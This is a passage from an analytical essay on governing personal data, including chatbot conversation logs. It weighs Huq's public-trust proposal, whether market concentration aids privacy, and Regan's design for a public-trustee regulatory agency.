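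Under Huq's scheme, a company would still hold the data on its own servers, and officials would have no immediate access to it. The public would be the beneficial owner, so the government would have to manage the data for everyone's benefit. The government could charge the company a fee and spend the money on residents. It could also forbid some uses, such as training facial recognition on people's photographs, or require valuable ones, such as tracking a contagious disease. If the government neglected its duties, a private citizen or a designated official, such as the state attorney general, could sue it.

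Huq points to two early examples. A bicycle-sharing company that wants to operate in Barcelona must give its location data to a city platform called Decidim, where residents can debate how to use it. Since 2019, New York City has required companies such as Uber to report where and when each trip begins and ends. The New York example fits Huq's proposal poorly because the city itself receives the records, and Huq's main safeguard against government snooping is that the government should not receive them.

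Huq accepts that data, unlike harbours and oyster beds, are non-rivalrous, and answers that judges have always made different rules for different assets. The difference may matter more than this answer suggests. A city that sells too many oyster licences soon has no oysters, which gives it a reason to stop. Data don't run out, so a city that charged companies for using them would have no such reason. It would gain the same interest in collecting data that the companies have now, and Helen might not care whether the city or the companies profited.

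Huq also recognises that powerful companies may capture a legislature, and relies on the courts to correct this. Some legal scholars reply that courts have neither the authority nor the expertise to run public trusts. A bicycle trip in Barcelona clearly belongs to Barcelona, but a chat is harder to assign to a city, because Ruth may live in one city and Helen in another, and OpenAI may store the chat in a third. Huq would extend the trust to what residents write on large online platforms, and expects that rules in even a few large cities could change how the platform companies behave.

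The hardest question is whether the public should own the data at all. Public ownership is attractive for bus-route and traffic data, which are useful mainly in bulk. But it would also make Helen's diagnosis an asset held for the benefit of her fellow residents, who might gain from uses she would hate. Huq wants limits like those on tax records to prevent this, in which case Helen's protection would come from the limits rather than from public ownership.

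### Could a few companies be easier to govern?

Concentrating data in a few firms might also make privacy easier to protect. If Hirsch is right that the harm from one company's loss of trust spreads across the whole industry, a larger company should behave better because it bears more of that harm itself.

Suppose that misusing chats earns a company 10 units and costs the industry 30 in lost trust. One of ten equal companies bears 3 of the 30 and comes out 7 ahead. A company with half the market bears 15 and loses 5 overall, so it does better to refrain. Misuse stops being profitable at a market share of one third. This assumes that people find out. If the chance of that is one in five, the expected loss to the industry falls from 30 to 6, and even a company with the entire market gains 4 by misusing the chats. Users who have nowhere else to go also punish a company less. The 30 units include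 only what companies lose, so Helen's loss doesn't affect the calculation unless it becomes a scandal.

King and colleagues' comparison gives this idea little support, since all six companies appeared to train on consumer chats by default, regardless of market share. Six companies are too few to be conclusive, though, and a company can be small in chatbots but very large elsewhere, as Amazon is. Adding more companies would not reliably solve the problem either, given Acemoglu and colleagues' findings on competing platforms.

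Secrecy is a less obvious advantage of concentration. In Jones and Tonetti's model, companies hoard data to keep rivals out. Hoarding also happens to limit how many strangers can read a user's chats. OpenAI resisted giving 20 million conversations to the news publishers partly on privacy grounds, though resisting served its commercial interests too. But hoarding keeps useful evaluation logs from the public, including logs of invented tests that contain no one's private information.

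The strongest argument for concentration is that a regulator has fewer companies to oversee. A single order from Judge Wang in 2025 changed what happened to deleted chats across ChatGPT. She could hardly have done that if thousands of small companies had held them. Her order made the chats less private, though, so control over a few companies can be used to weaken privacy as well as to protect it.

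Data held by a few firms should be easy to regulate, but governments have so far made little use of this opportunity. Van Loo observes in *The Missing Regulatory State* that regulators have monitored the largest platforms unusually little, even though these platforms watch individuals more extensively than any companies in history. Size gives a company lawyers, lobbyists and knowledge that the regulator lacks. Rules can also increase concentration. Walker quotes Orson Swindle, then a member of the Federal Trade Commission, who asked whether privacy rules would strengthen the bigger companies while small ones faced costly barriers to entry.

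### Regan's later answer

By 2020 Regan no longer assumed that no company controlled much of the network. Regan (2020), in *A Design for Public Trustee and Privacy Protection Regulation*, argues that large platforms have made notice and consent obsolete because so much of social, political and economic life now runs through them. She is concerned about the private power that personal data give a company, including the power to undercut rivals and to aim misleading political messages at the people most likely to believe them.

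Regan would make the largest companies public trustees, with a legal duty to handle personal data in the public interest. Huq uses a similar phrase but makes the government the trustee, whereas Regan puts the duty on the companies and would create a federal agency to enforce it. The duty would apply to "data barons" and not to small organisations with limited information on their own customers. Lawmakers have drawn that line by size. When Regan wrote, California's privacy act exempted companies with less than $25 million in annual gross income. A small company offering a therapy chatbot could fall below such a threshold and still hold very sensitive information about thousands of people.

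Other proposals go further. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *From Private Bads to Public Goods* proposes adapting public utility rules to dominant platforms, since they have become the infrastructure of public debate. Some politicians would break the companies up. Regan borrows the law professor Frank Pasquale's distinction between "Jeffersonians", who trust antitrust law, and "Hamiltonians", who would leave large companies intact and write specific rules for them. Her agency is mostly Hamiltonian. That approach seems better for conversation logs, because splitting OpenAI into three companies could leave each of them with a copy of Ruth's chat.

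Most of Regan's design is meant to stop the companies from capturing the agency. She draws on Scott Hempling, who describes capture as an attitude of too much passivity and too little curiosity that develops when a regulator has fewer resources than the companies it oversees. Several people would lead the agency for overlapping five-year terms. Fees from the companies would fund it, so that neither Congress nor the president could cut off its funding. Technologists, data scientists and ethicists would outnumber lawyers. She would also keep the word "privacy" out of its name, perhaps calling it the Data Trustee Board, because people who think they have nothing to hide don't rally to support privacy.

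Regan wants the agency to work collaboratively with companies, learning what they do with data before judging whether it serves the public, and to be strong enough to stop them when it doesn't. These aims are in tension, because an agency that depends on companies for its information and income may find it much easier to collaborate with them than to stop them.

The independence of Regan's board from politicians would also be uncertain. Its members could lose their posts only for a well-defined cause, roughly the protection the law gave members of the Federal Trade Commission. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the commission's two Democratic members without claiming any such cause.
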